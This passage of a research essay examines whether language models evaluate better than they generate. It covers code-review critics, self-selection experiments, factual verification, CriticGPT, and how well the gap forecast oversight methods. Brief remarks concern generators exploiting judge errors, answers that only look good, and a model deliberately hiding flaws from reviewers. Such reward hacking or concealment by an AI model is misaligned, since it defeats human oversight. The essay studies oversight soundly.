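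Anthropic adds that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they may have ignored other wrong findings without marking them. At Google, only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in the code review system received explicit feedback. If Anthropic's engineers gave feedback as rarely, up to a tenth of the findings they rated could have been wrong.

Acceptance rates have a similar weakness. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a programmer can apply a suggested edit or close a discussion without fixing the problem. The rates also don't account for bugs that the reviewer missed.

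*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) assessed 269 ChatGPT comments that did not match anything a human reviewer had written. It rated 43% as meaningful, 25% as not meaningful and 32% as generic, such as requests to double-check the change. One of the less useful comments warned that two log messages might duplicate each other, although the program could never print both at once.

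Human reviewers also do more than look for defects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the models' comments were about defects or possible improvements in the code. People raised these too, but also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and shared knowledge with colleagues. A model that finds more bugs than a person therefore replaces only part of a human review.

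The most direct evidence that a critic adds something to human review comes from bugs that people had missed. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a retrospective test on bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. An automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users. The reviewer's practical value also depends on how many false alarms engineers would have had to check.

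## Does evaluation stay ahead of generation as models improve?

The generation-evaluation gap is useful for forecasting only if evaluating is easier for a model than generating, and stays easier as models improve. Experiments since 2023 suggest that this condition holds on some tasks but not on others. Larger models are better evaluators, but they also write better answers, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Overall, their evaluation has kept up with their generation but has not clearly improved faster.

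### Why checking should be easier, and when it isn't

The usual argument that evaluation is easier than generation starts with puzzles such as Sudoku. Filling in a grid can take a long search, but checking a finished one only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Complexity theorists draw the same distinction for large grids, and Leike and colleagues relied on it in 2018.

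The theory assumes that the checker follows the right procedure without mistakes. A language model may have learned the rules of Sudoku and still overlook a repeated digit. The theory also describes how the work grows with problem size, so it doesn't directly apply to a single small puzzle.

Many tasks differ from Sudoku in more basic ways. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish the computational gap between generating and evaluating in such puzzles from a factual gap and an aesthetic gap. The factual gap is like the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. The aesthetic gap is like that of a reader who can recognize great prose but can't write it. Neither gap is mathematically guaranteed, and the analogy with Sudoku fails in at least three situations.

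- **Open-ended quality.** A finished Sudoku contains everything needed to check it, but a good essay doesn't come with a proof that it is good. Programs are a mixed case. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but no single input proves that it has none, so an evaluator may have to search for flaws as hard as the programmer searched for a solution.
- **Missing knowledge.** A model that never learned who won a match cannot work it out by studying a proposed answer.
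- **Shared errors.** The checker in complexity theory doesn't share the solver's misconceptions. When a model evaluates its own answer, the false belief that produced a mistake can also make the mistake look right.

Using a different company's model as the evaluator reduces the last problem but may not remove it. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about past stock-market prices. Both were more than 90% accurate, but they got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

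### The gap in models of different sizes

Song and colleagues provide the broadest measurements. They tested 21 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on the grade-school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model evaluated its own answers in several ways. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to the word "Correct", had it explain its reasoning and then give either a score from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict, and had it compare answers in a knockout tournament.

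Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves this way, even when they solve a fair share of the problems. They cite three models with accuracies of 11% to 26% and report that the gap was zero or negative for nearly all scoring methods. Their results support this only for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, which had a negative gap in six of eight variants. The smallest Qwen-2 and Llama-2 models had positive gaps in seven of eight. But with step-by-step scoring, all three models' gaps were below one percentage point, so their evaluations were of little practical use.

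The scoring method could change the sign of the gap. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, keeping the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" lowered accuracy by 5.6 points in one variant, while step-by-step scoring raised it by 1.7. Different methods also made different mistakes. The largest Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three methods, but 3.7 points from keeping only answers that passed all three. Measuring the gap with a single prompt may therefore underestimate how well a model can evaluate.

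With step-by-step scoring, the relative gap rose with the computation used in pre-training. Song and colleagues suggest that within a model family it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase would add about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no clear trend. Part of the rise in the relative gap follows from how it is defined, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that evaluation pulls ahead as models grow.

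### How much of the trend is arithmetic?

In the earlier two-answer example, a judge's relative gap is 2*p*(*q* − ½), where *p* is the generator's accuracy and *q* is how often the judge picks the right answer from a mixed pair. If *q* stays the same, the relative gap rises in proportion to *p*. A family of models could therefore show a rising relative gap just because its larger models solve more problems.

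Dividing the relative gap by accuracy roughly removes this effect. In the two-answer case, the result is 2*q* − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows this ratio for three model families, using Song and colleagues' results with step-by-step scoring and a cutoff of 8 out of 10.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative gap | Relative gap divided by accuracy |
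|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11% | 0.0 | −0.1% | −0.01 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 33% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 0.14 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 64% | 1.7 | 8.0% | 0.13 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70% | 1.8 | 8.4% | 0.12 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 75% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26% | 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 49% | 2.8 | 10.0% | 0.20 |
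| Qwen-2 7B | 76% | 2.0 | 13.7% | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 82% | 2.1 | 14.3% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2 7B | 12% | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| Llama-2 13B | 22% | 1.0 | 1.8% | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48% | 3.4 | 12.2% | 0.25 |

Higher accuracy alone explains much of the growth in the relative gap in some model families and little in others. In Qwen-2, it would have raised the gap from 10.0% at 1.5 billion parameters to 16.7% at 72 billion, more than the measured 14.3%. In Llama-2, it would have raised the gap only from 0.4% for the smallest model to 1.6% for the largest, far below the measured 12.2%. Qwen-1.5 lies in between. Its value in the last column changes little between 4 and 32 billion parameters, then jumps at 72 billion.

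The calculation is rough, because Song and colleagues filtered 128 answers by score instead of choosing between two, and averaged the relative gap question by question. But it suggests that judging skill, in this sense, rises steeply among the weakest models and then often levels off. After that point, the relative gap keeps rising mostly because generation improves.

Larger models may still be becoming better judges even though the last column is level, since they also have subtler mistakes to catch. Song and colleagues tested this by changing the generator and the evaluator separately, and found that a larger evaluator produced a larger gap when the generator stayed the same. This is clearer evidence than the relative trend, because the generator's accuracy could not have caused the change. A stronger generator shrinks the gap, so the two effects oppose each other when one model takes both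 roles.

The trend was also less regular in models trained to follow instructions, which now do most of the judging. It appeared in the chat versions of Llama-2, of which there were only three, but not in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 or the instruction-following versions of Qwen-2.5.

#### When training uses up the gap

A model can also lose its gap by training on its own answers after filtering them itself. Song and colleagues had each of four Qwen-1.5 models answer math problems, train on the answers it accepted, and repeat the cycle. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

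The answers became less varied. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Variety declined when the 72-billion-parameter model filtered the answers, but not when the researchers filtered them against the known right answers. So even a better evaluator let through wrong answers, which the generator then learned to repeat.

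A model can be a good judge and still have a gap near zero, because its developers may already have used its evaluations in training. Song and colleagues mention this as one reason instruction-following models are harder to interpret, since the fine-tuning of some recent ones, such as Llama 3.1, already includes a form of self-improvement.

### Sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and told them to reason step by step both when solving and when checking. Most models had a gap close to zero or below, so they could not benefit from evaluation, even though Sudoku should have been the ideal case for it. Checking a solution means looking at only twelve groups of four digits.

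The exceptions were a few of the largest models. The largest Qwen-2 solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the answers it accepted were right. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 1.7% and 7.2%. Size alone was not enough, since the Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of the same size had slightly negative gaps. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included examples of people checking math solutions but not Sudoku grids. If so, a model's advantage in checking depends on whether it saw similar checks in training, as well as on how easy the check is in principle.

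Trivia gave the opposite result. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, no model's gap reached one percentage point, and many gaps were negative. Qwen-2's accuracy rose from 7% in the smallest model to 41% in the largest, but the larger models' evaluations were no more useful for choosing among their answers. We would expect this if a model that lacks a fact can neither produce nor recognize it. However, the only evaluation method the researchers reported for this task was the "Correct" probability, which had also failed for some models in math.

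### Models that write better than they judge

Some researchers argue that people usually understand good work before they can produce it, and that language models do the reverse. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and crowdworkers judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model had to pick the correct response from a list.

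On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing. Both models did so on seven. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the other summaries were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases.

West and colleagues also tested models with questions about their own writing. GPT-4 generated a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, but its answer to a question about the story was that the friends had sketched only one design.

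These results don't directly measure the generation-evaluation gap, because they compare GPT-4 with people. GPT-4 was a worse judge than people on many tasks where it was a better writer, but its choices might not have made its own answers worse. Most of the options in the choosing tasks also came from existing datasets rather than from the model. Still, the comparison with people is close to the standard for a usable evaluator, and the sharp drop in performance on subtly wrong summaries was a good reason to doubt language-model judges in 2023.

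Reasoning models appear to have reduced this weakness on problems they can work through. They did much better than GPT-4o on Tan and colleagues' test of hard pairs, but it did not include summaries or dialogue, so it can't show whether the rest of the paradox remains.

#### Choosing among one's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, measured something much closer to the gap. A model wrote several answers to a question, saw them all in one prompt and picked the one it judged best. The researchers compared the quality of its choice with that of a random answer from the same set. They tested models from Phi-3 and Llama-2 to GPT-4 Turbo on math, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended requests.

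In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random one. The worst case was the smallest Llama-2 on trivia, where choosing lowered accuracy from 37% to 20%. More examples in the prompt usually helped a little, but examples with written reasoning made almost no difference.

"Not significantly better" is a weaker finding than "no better", though. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the math problems rose from 93.6% to 94.3%, or about nine more questions out of 1,319. That is too few to rule out chance, but it is about a tenth of the possible improvement. Jiang and colleagues note that the difference between choosing and writing tended to grow with model strength. For four of the strongest models they tested, accuracy rose in 14 of 15 experiments. If each result were equally likely to go either way, this would happen about once in 2,000 tries, although results from the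 same questions are not independent.

The disagreement with Song and colleagues is therefore smaller than it seems. For the largest Llama-2 base model on the same math problems, Jiang and colleagues measured an improvement of 2.2 points and Song and colleagues one of 3.4. Song and colleagues had 128 answers per question and could detect smaller effects. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 do conflict. Jiang and colleagues measured a loss of 3.6 points, and Song and colleagues a gain of 2.1. This may be because a weak model can score answers one at a time more easily than it can compare them in a long prompt, but Jiang and colleagues found little difference when they tried separate scores.

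The plausibility of the wrong answers mattered here too. When Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong math answers by 100, the models became much better at choosing the right answer. They could evaluate answers, but had trouble recognizing the kind of mistake they tended to make themselves.

The way models learn may also contribute. Most language models learn by predicting the next word, which is closer to writing than to judging. Jiang and colleagues tested two older models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, that had learned to restore missing or altered text. Choosing among answers improved their accuracy by four to six points on trivia and questions about common misconceptions. These models also differed from the others in their training data, so the result does not prove the training objective was the cause.

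The math test is hard to rerun with reasoning models because they solve nearly all of its problems, leaving few wrong answers to distinguish from correct ones. There is less reason to expect these models to change the trivia result, since more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact.

#### Correcting an answer without outside help

Huang and colleagues raised a related objection in 2023, arguing that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information, such as a known answer or the result of running code. As Jiang and colleagues describe the criticism, the reported successes of self-correction often started from unusually poor first answers. Self-correction might also be no better than self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one.

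Comparing filtering with a vote matters because a vote needs no evaluator. Song and colleagues compare the filtered answers with the generator's average accuracy, so a positive gap by their measure does not show that filtering beats a vote. But a vote works only when answers can match exactly, so it cannot pick the best of ten essays, which is the kind of task for which most oversight methods need an evaluator.

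Huang and colleagues saw more promise for self-correction outside reasoning tasks. Jiang and colleagues examined several such tasks from an earlier study in which models had seemed to improve their answers through their own feedback. One task was to write a sentence containing certain words. Revisions often just made the sentence longer, which raised the score even when they didn't address the model's own criticism. When asked to choose between earlier and revised answers on five tasks, models chose the revised one only 47% to 59% of the time.

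Training has since changed the result for reasoning in at least one case. Shao and colleagues rewarded a proof-writing model for assessing its own work honestly, and it learned to pick out its better proofs without outside help, although its training had relied on experts' scores and a separate critic. The objection is therefore stronger for models that haven't been trained to check their work than for models that have.

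### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

Davidson and colleagues found a stage between not knowing a fact at all and knowing it well enough to both state and recognize it, although the trivia results had suggested there was none. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. During training they tested whether a model could name the cure, confirm the right cure when asked, and reject a wrong one.

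All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. The gap usually closed as training continued, although one small model kept it to the end. When the researchers switched the training to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the old ones but kept much of their ability to recognize them, and larger models kept more.

The researchers looked for the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which vary in how much coverage they get on the web. With very little coverage, a model could neither state nor verify a result. With more, it could verify the result but not reliably state it. With a great deal, it could do both, though the models never reached this last stage for lottery numbers.

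For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose it checks two scores for the same game, one right and one wrong. If the checks are independent, it would accept only the right score in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the rest it would accept or reject both, and if a coin toss settled those, it would pick the right score 84% of the time overall.

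This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found almost no gap on factual questions, but the two studies used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false claims themselves, while Song and colleagues used wrong answers that the model had written, presumably because those answers fit what it had learned. A model may easily reject false claims from another source and still be unable to choose among its own answers, as best-of-N requires. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N. Their result is more relevant to a judge that assesses another model's factual claims, as long as the two models do not make the same factual errors.

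More reasoning did not close this gap. It hardly changed how often the models recalled facts or how accurately they verified facts overall, though OpenAI's models became more likely to accept claims, whether right or wrong. The smaller models in each family, which had learned partly from larger ones, had wider gaps. A wide factual gap can therefore reflect weaker recall rather than better judgment.

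Evaluators have particular trouble with facts that change. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a song for a given position on a weekly music chart if it had held that position a week earlier or later. A judge with this weakness might approve an outdated claim that it would no longer make itself.

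### Do models know more than their verdicts show?

Two studies from 2026 examine how much a model's evaluations depend on how researchers obtain them. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their answers were true, much as Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022. The baseline was each model's confidence, calculated from the average probability of the words in its answer.

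| | Science questions: confidence | Science questions: self-check | Misconceptions: confidence | Misconceptions: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The figures give the chance that a right answer receives a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Self-checks helped the Qwen models greatly on science questions. On questions built around common misconceptions, they helped much less or did harm, and TinyLlama usually assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. We would expect this if a model that has learned a myth also rates it as correct.

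However, the baseline was weak. Adding the words' probabilities instead of averaging them gave Qwen 7B a score of 0.75 on science and 0.74 on misconceptions, without having the model review the answer. The scores also compare answers to different questions, so a model that recognized easy questions would score higher. The DeepSeek result provides little evidence about reasoning models, because Phalod took the verdict from the next word and gave the model no chance to reason.

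In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, math and science answers to evaluate, and recorded the numbers inside each network as it processed them. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers, rather than on the models' verdicts, to predict how a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, had scored the same answers for qualities such as logic and factual accuracy.

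On most tasks the classifiers beat the small models' written verdicts by more than 20 points on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. The classifiers scored about 80–90 at separating good answers from poor ones, but only 50–60 at predicting the exact score out of 5. Filtering training data with such a classifier helped another model about as much as filtering with DeepSeek-V3's scores. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluation requires much less capacity than generation, and that small models lose much of their ability to evaluate when they have to write out their judgments.

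The evidence is better for the second claim than for the first. The classifiers learned from DeepSeek-V3's scores, so a large model still supplied the standard, and its scores may be wrong. There was also only one answer to each question, so the researchers did not test choosing among several. Still, the study supports the suspicion that a prompt can understate what a model is able to evaluate, as Saunders and colleagues found when discriminators outperformed written critiques.

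### Where the gap is positive, absent or reversed

Studies that compare many models usually find that better solvers are also better judges. Tan and colleagues found the two abilities about equal on hard problems. West and colleagues found the link weaker in GPT-4 than in people. But a strong link only means both abilities rise together. In Song and colleagues' math results, the gap between evaluating and generating did not grow with accuracy. The kind of task is a better guide to whether a model's evaluations can improve its answers.

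| Task | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | Small and usually positive, except in the weakest models | Song and colleagues; the strongest models in Jiang and colleagues |
| Sudoku | Absent in most models, large in a few of the largest | Song and colleagues |
| Facts, choosing among the model's own answers | About zero | Song and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues |
| Facts, checking claims from elsewhere | Positive while a fact is only partly learned | Davidson and colleagues |
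| Common misconceptions | About zero when choosing; self-checks can favor wrong answers in small models | Jiang and colleagues, Phalod |
| Difficult code | Apparently reversed in 2024, on an indirect measure | Tan and colleagues |
| Summaries and helpful conversation | Positive in tests with human raters | Saunders and colleagues, Lee and colleagues |

The evidence is thinnest for open-ended work, which matters most for oversight. Most studies use tasks where a program can check the answers, because the gap is easy to measure there. *Variation in Verification* (2025), for example, covers math, knowledge and language problems with objective answers. Without a known answer, people or another model must judge whether the selected responses are better, so the result depends on how well they judge. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4's scores on open-ended requests and found changes of at most about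 half a point out of ten, mostly negative for weaker models and slightly positive for the strongest.

A task can also move from one row's pattern to another as models improve. Small models showed no gap on Sudoku, but some large ones did. For a single fact, the gap lasts from when a model begins to recognize the fact until it can recall the fact reliably. A gap measured in one generation of models may therefore be a poor predictor of the gap in the next, even on the same task.

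## How well did the measured gap predict each date?

The generation-evaluation gap differs between tasks and can close as models improve, but researchers in 2022 might still have been able to use it to predict which methods were about to work. A measurement counts as a prediction only if someone published it before the method became usable, it came with a threshold at which the method should start to work, and the outcome could have proved it wrong.

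By these rules, nobody predicted any of the dates from the gap, because nobody named a threshold. We can apply a more generous test by choosing thresholds in hindsight and considering what a careful reader would have concluded at the time. This test is biased towards finding that the gap predicted the dates, because we can easily find a threshold that fits once we know them.

### Three possible signals

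The only obvious threshold for the gap is zero, and the gap exceeds zero for almost any evaluator that has learned something about the task. Saunders and colleagues point out that choosing answers with a discriminator or with critiques lowers answer quality only if the evaluator does worse than chance. In the earlier two-answer example, a judge that picks the right answer from 51% of mixed pairs raises a generator's accuracy from 60% to about 60.5%, so the gap is positive even though the judge is too weak to replace a labeler.

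A better threshold is the improvement that a human labeler would achieve by choosing among the same answers. If *q* is again the chance of picking the right answer from a mixed pair, the formula from the two-answer example gives

$$\frac{\text{gain from the model}}{\text{gain from the labeler}} = \frac{q_{\text{model}} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{q_{\text{labeler}} - \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

The generator's accuracy cancels out of the ratio, and the model matches the labeler when the ratio reaches 1. If the model picks correctly 75% of the time and the labeler 85%, the ratio is 0.71. Saunders and colleagues did not calculate this ratio for summaries. They would have needed a second group of labelers to compare with the model, because they already used human verdicts to measure quality.

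The natural threshold for an evaluator's agreement with people is the rate at which people agree with each other. Evaluators can fail this test, as the smallest PaLM 2 judge did. But a result holds only for the kind of answers tested. GPT-4 passed when judging chatbots of very different quality, and GPT-4o later did poorly on pairs of answers to hard problems.

Forecasters could most easily have derived a date from the trend in accuracy with model size. They would extend the line to the rate at which people agree with each other, read off the model size, and estimate when someone would train a model that large. Suppose a judge agrees with people 69% of the time at 50 billion parameters, people agree with each other 74% of the time, and each tenfold increase in size adds five points. The judge then needs 500 billion parameters to match people. If each tenfold increase adds four points, it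 needs about 890 billion, and if it adds six, about 340 billion. A small error in the slope can therefore move the date by years.

### Predictions and outcomes

| Method | Gap measured beforehand | Other evidence beforehand | What it implied | Usable | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Not measured | Larger models better at picking the helpful, honest or harmless answer (December 2021) | Might work with the largest models | December 2022 | Gap: none. Size trend: 12 months |
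| Language-model judges | Not measured | Larger models better at evaluating answers (July 2022) | Strong models could judge weaker ones | June 2023 | Gap: none. Size trend: 11 months |
| AI preference labels | Positive on summaries, using a trained discriminator (June 2022) | GPT-4 matched the human agreement level on chatbot answers (June 2023) | From the gap, labels better than chance. From agreement, labels about as good as people's | September 2023 | Gap: 15 months. Agreement: 3 months |
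| Critique models, summaries | Not measured | Little | Nothing definite | June 2022 | None |
| Critique models, code | Not measured on code. On summaries, critiques improved selection but trailed the discriminator (June 2022) | Critics helped people find flaws in summaries (June 2022) | Critics would help but leave out some flaws they detected | Mid-2024 | About 24 months, from a different task |

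Nobody had published a measured gap for harmlessness before constitutional AI worked. The trend with model size in the 2021 comparisons was in the right direction, but it didn't show how large a model would need to be. Bai and colleagues tested their judges' accuracy first and presented the result as a reason to try AI feedback. Their largest judge was slightly less accurate than the preference models trained on human labels. Anyone who required the judge to match those models would have waited for a larger one, but the method worked without it.

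The closest earlier measurement for judges came from Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models evaluate answers better and that weaker models' answers are easier to evaluate. This fits what Zheng and colleagues found a year later, that GPT-4 agreed with people far more often when the chatbots being compared were unequal in quality. That result was easy to expect, though, because any judge can see a large difference in quality more easily. The earlier finding also didn't indicate whether the first adequate judge would be GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a later model.

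AI preference labels are the only method for which someone had published a positive gap well in advance on a similar task. But the discriminator had learned from thousands of human judgments, and its gap showed only that it chose better than chance. The agreement result from June 2023 is much closer to a real prediction, because it had a threshold that GPT-4 could have missed and it concerned the same kind of choice that a labeler makes. However, Zheng and colleagues used a different model and wanted to rank chatbots, not train them. Lee and colleagues also published only three months later, so they had probably begun their experiments before they could have read the result.

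Critics of summaries have no lead time because the same paper reported the gap and the benefit to reviewers.

The published measurements of the gap were two years old and covered summaries rather than code. Jan Leike (2022) gave some informal evidence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He called the discriminator-critique gap on summaries "surprisingly small" and added that OpenAI had since struggled to find a clean example of the problem, even on a code dataset built for the purpose. A small gap does not show that a code critic is useful, because there would also be no gap if the discriminator and the critic both missed 80% of the bugs.

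The lead times in the table do not show that the gap predicted when each method would work. A positive gap on summaries in June 2022 was equally consistent with AI labels becoming usable a month later or five years later. The gap did not predict the order of events either, since the evidence in late 2022 was strongest for critics, but critics of code came last.

### False alarms and misses

The gap wrongly predicted that models would soon correct their own mistakes. The positive results of 2022 could easily have led a reader to expect this, but later work by Huang and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues gave it little support. The evidence from summaries does not contradict that work, because it came from models with special training on a different kind of task. Still, a positive gap was not enough to predict that self-correction would work.

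A second wrong prediction was about critique. Using critiques to select summaries improved the summaries, which suggested that critiques would also help people choose between two answers. In 2022, critiques made these comparisons faster, but neither that year's critique models nor an early version of CriticGPT clearly made them more accurate. These failures matter more for training than the successes do, because training with human feedback usually relies on comparisons.

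The human agreement level instead missed cases where AI feedback worked. The constitutional AI judge had not caught up with the human-trained preference models, and the smallest PaLM 2 judge was well below human agreement, yet both produced labels that trained good assistants. If a preference model averages out scattered mistakes, the human agreement level is too strict a threshold for training labels. It can be too lenient when a judge picks the best answer to a single prompt, because there is no averaging, or when a judge supplies rewards throughout a long training run, because the generator learns to exploit the judge's errors.

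All four methods eventually worked, which makes them a biased sample for this kind of test. A signal that always predicted success would look perfect on them. Debate is the best available example of a method that was not ready, and the 2022 measurements predicted this fairly well. After their simplified debate lost to the plain discriminator, Saunders and colleagues inferred that debate might be harder to get working at first than critique with a human reader. A person can look at several critiques and ignore the bad ones, whereas the automatic version needs a model that reliably recognizes a good critique.

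Later work fits this order. CriticGPT assisted people in 2024, and DeepSeek's proof critic helped human reviewers before it replaced them. Saunders and colleagues offered the inference tentatively and gave no dates, but unlike the positive gaps, it could have been contradicted by later events.

### Was the discriminator-critique gap the wrong quantity?

A critic is useful when it finds problems that a reviewer misses, but the discriminator-critique gap compares the critic with a discriminator, so a flat gap didn't rule out a useful critic. CriticGPT succeeded without any evidence that the gap had shrunk, even though OpenAI had called reducing it a priority.

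Suppose a reviewer working alone finds a bug with probability *h*, the critic names it with probability *c*, and a discriminator detects it with probability *d*. If the two searches are independent and the reviewer accepts every valid comment, the critic raises the reviewer's chance of finding the bug by

$$1 - (1-h)(1-c) - h = c(1-h)$$

The discriminator's probability *d* does not affect how many bugs an assisted reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds 25% of bugs alone would find 62.5% with help from a model whose critiques name half of all bugs, even if its discriminator detects 80% and the gap is therefore large. A model whose critiques name only 25% and whose discriminator also detects 25% has no gap, but it would raise the reviewer's rate only to about 44%, so the model with the large gap is the better assistant.

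The same formula gives a rough estimate for the critics of 2022. Labelers found the planted flaw in misleading summaries 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. This implies that the critic pointed out the flaw and convinced labelers about 25% of the time, nearly as often as people found it themselves. The estimate ignores valid critiques that labelers rejected and flaws that were hard for both labelers and the critic. Still, it compares the critic with the person, and repeating it on code would have forecast CriticGPT much better than the gap did.

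Saunders and colleagues came closest to this in a variant where a person saw eight critiques of each summary and judged it by the worst valid one. This method selected better summaries than using a single critique did, even when the model had picked that critique as the most helpful of eight. It still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. The experiment was closer to real use, but it had no unaided reviewer as a baseline.

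Comparing a critic with a discriminator has another problem when people don't know the right answer. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A discriminator trained on human labels would learn to call the vulnerable code safe. A critic might outperform it by pointing out the vulnerability anyway, because the critic could predict that a person would be able to confirm it once they saw it. This may partly explain why CriticGPT's developers found that critics often caught planted bugs where a discriminator was confidently wrong.

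Leike wrote in December 2022 that a model could be useful despite the gap, as long as people had some other way to find the flaws it left out. He also suggested that a fairly weak critic may have helped so much because the labelers weren't very careful, or because models that aren't very smart may still be good at noticing random flaws.

The same essay describes a measurement that would have been more informative, in which researchers make an answer deliberately better or worse, then test how quickly and accurately people can tell the versions apart with different kinds of assistance. McAleese and colleagues later used a similar method when they had contractors plant bugs. So OpenAI had a suitable test in mind about 18 months before CriticGPT, but the published gap did not come from that test.

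The gap still matters once a critic is used in training. If a model can write some good answers but cannot explain what is wrong with worse ones, training on critiques may reward answers that only look good. Saunders and colleagues therefore wanted critique to be at least as strong as generation, though they call this reasoning highly speculative. A critic can help reviewers long before it meets this condition for safe training.

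### What researchers said in advance

OpenAI's clearest public statement of its expectations is *Our approach to alignment research*, which Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published in August 2022, two months after the critique paper. They planned to train models with human feedback, then train models that help people evaluate, and finally have models do alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The last step depends on the claim that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it".

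The post gives no date for any of this and says it was unclear when models would be capable enough to contribute to alignment research. It also warns that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant. For code, it announces a set of tasks that people would find very hard to evaluate without help, and expresses hope of releasing it soon. This shows that code was seen as the next test for critics, but the post does not say how strong a critic would have to be.

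Leike's essay gives the fullest defense of the claim that evaluating is easier than generating. He argues that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, that buyers can compare phones they could not build, and that companies can assess employees in much less time than the work takes. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's labelers agree with each other.

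That comparison makes peer review look more consistent than it is, because committees reject most papers and will often agree by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, while two labelers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. On this assumption, 77% agreement is 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and labelers who agree 75% of the time are 50% of the way. Reviewers still do much better than chance, as Leike says. But the example is about people evaluating other people's work, so it is only indirect evidence about a model's ability to evaluate its own.

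Leike himself listed exceptions, where evaluating is harder than generating. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognize one in encrypted data. Someone who wants to deceive the evaluator can also make evaluation much harder. He doubted that reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it, because rewriting a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. CriticGPT later found many bugs without running the code, but people had planted those bugs, so the result doesn't settle his worry about a model that hides a flaw on purpose.

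In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from February 2023, Leike said more directly that people miss many bugs in a large program, but can much more easily check whether a bug is real once a model points it out. CriticGPT helped reviewers in this way 16 months later. But Leike's claim was about the mechanism, and would have been just as true if a good enough critic had taken another ten years.

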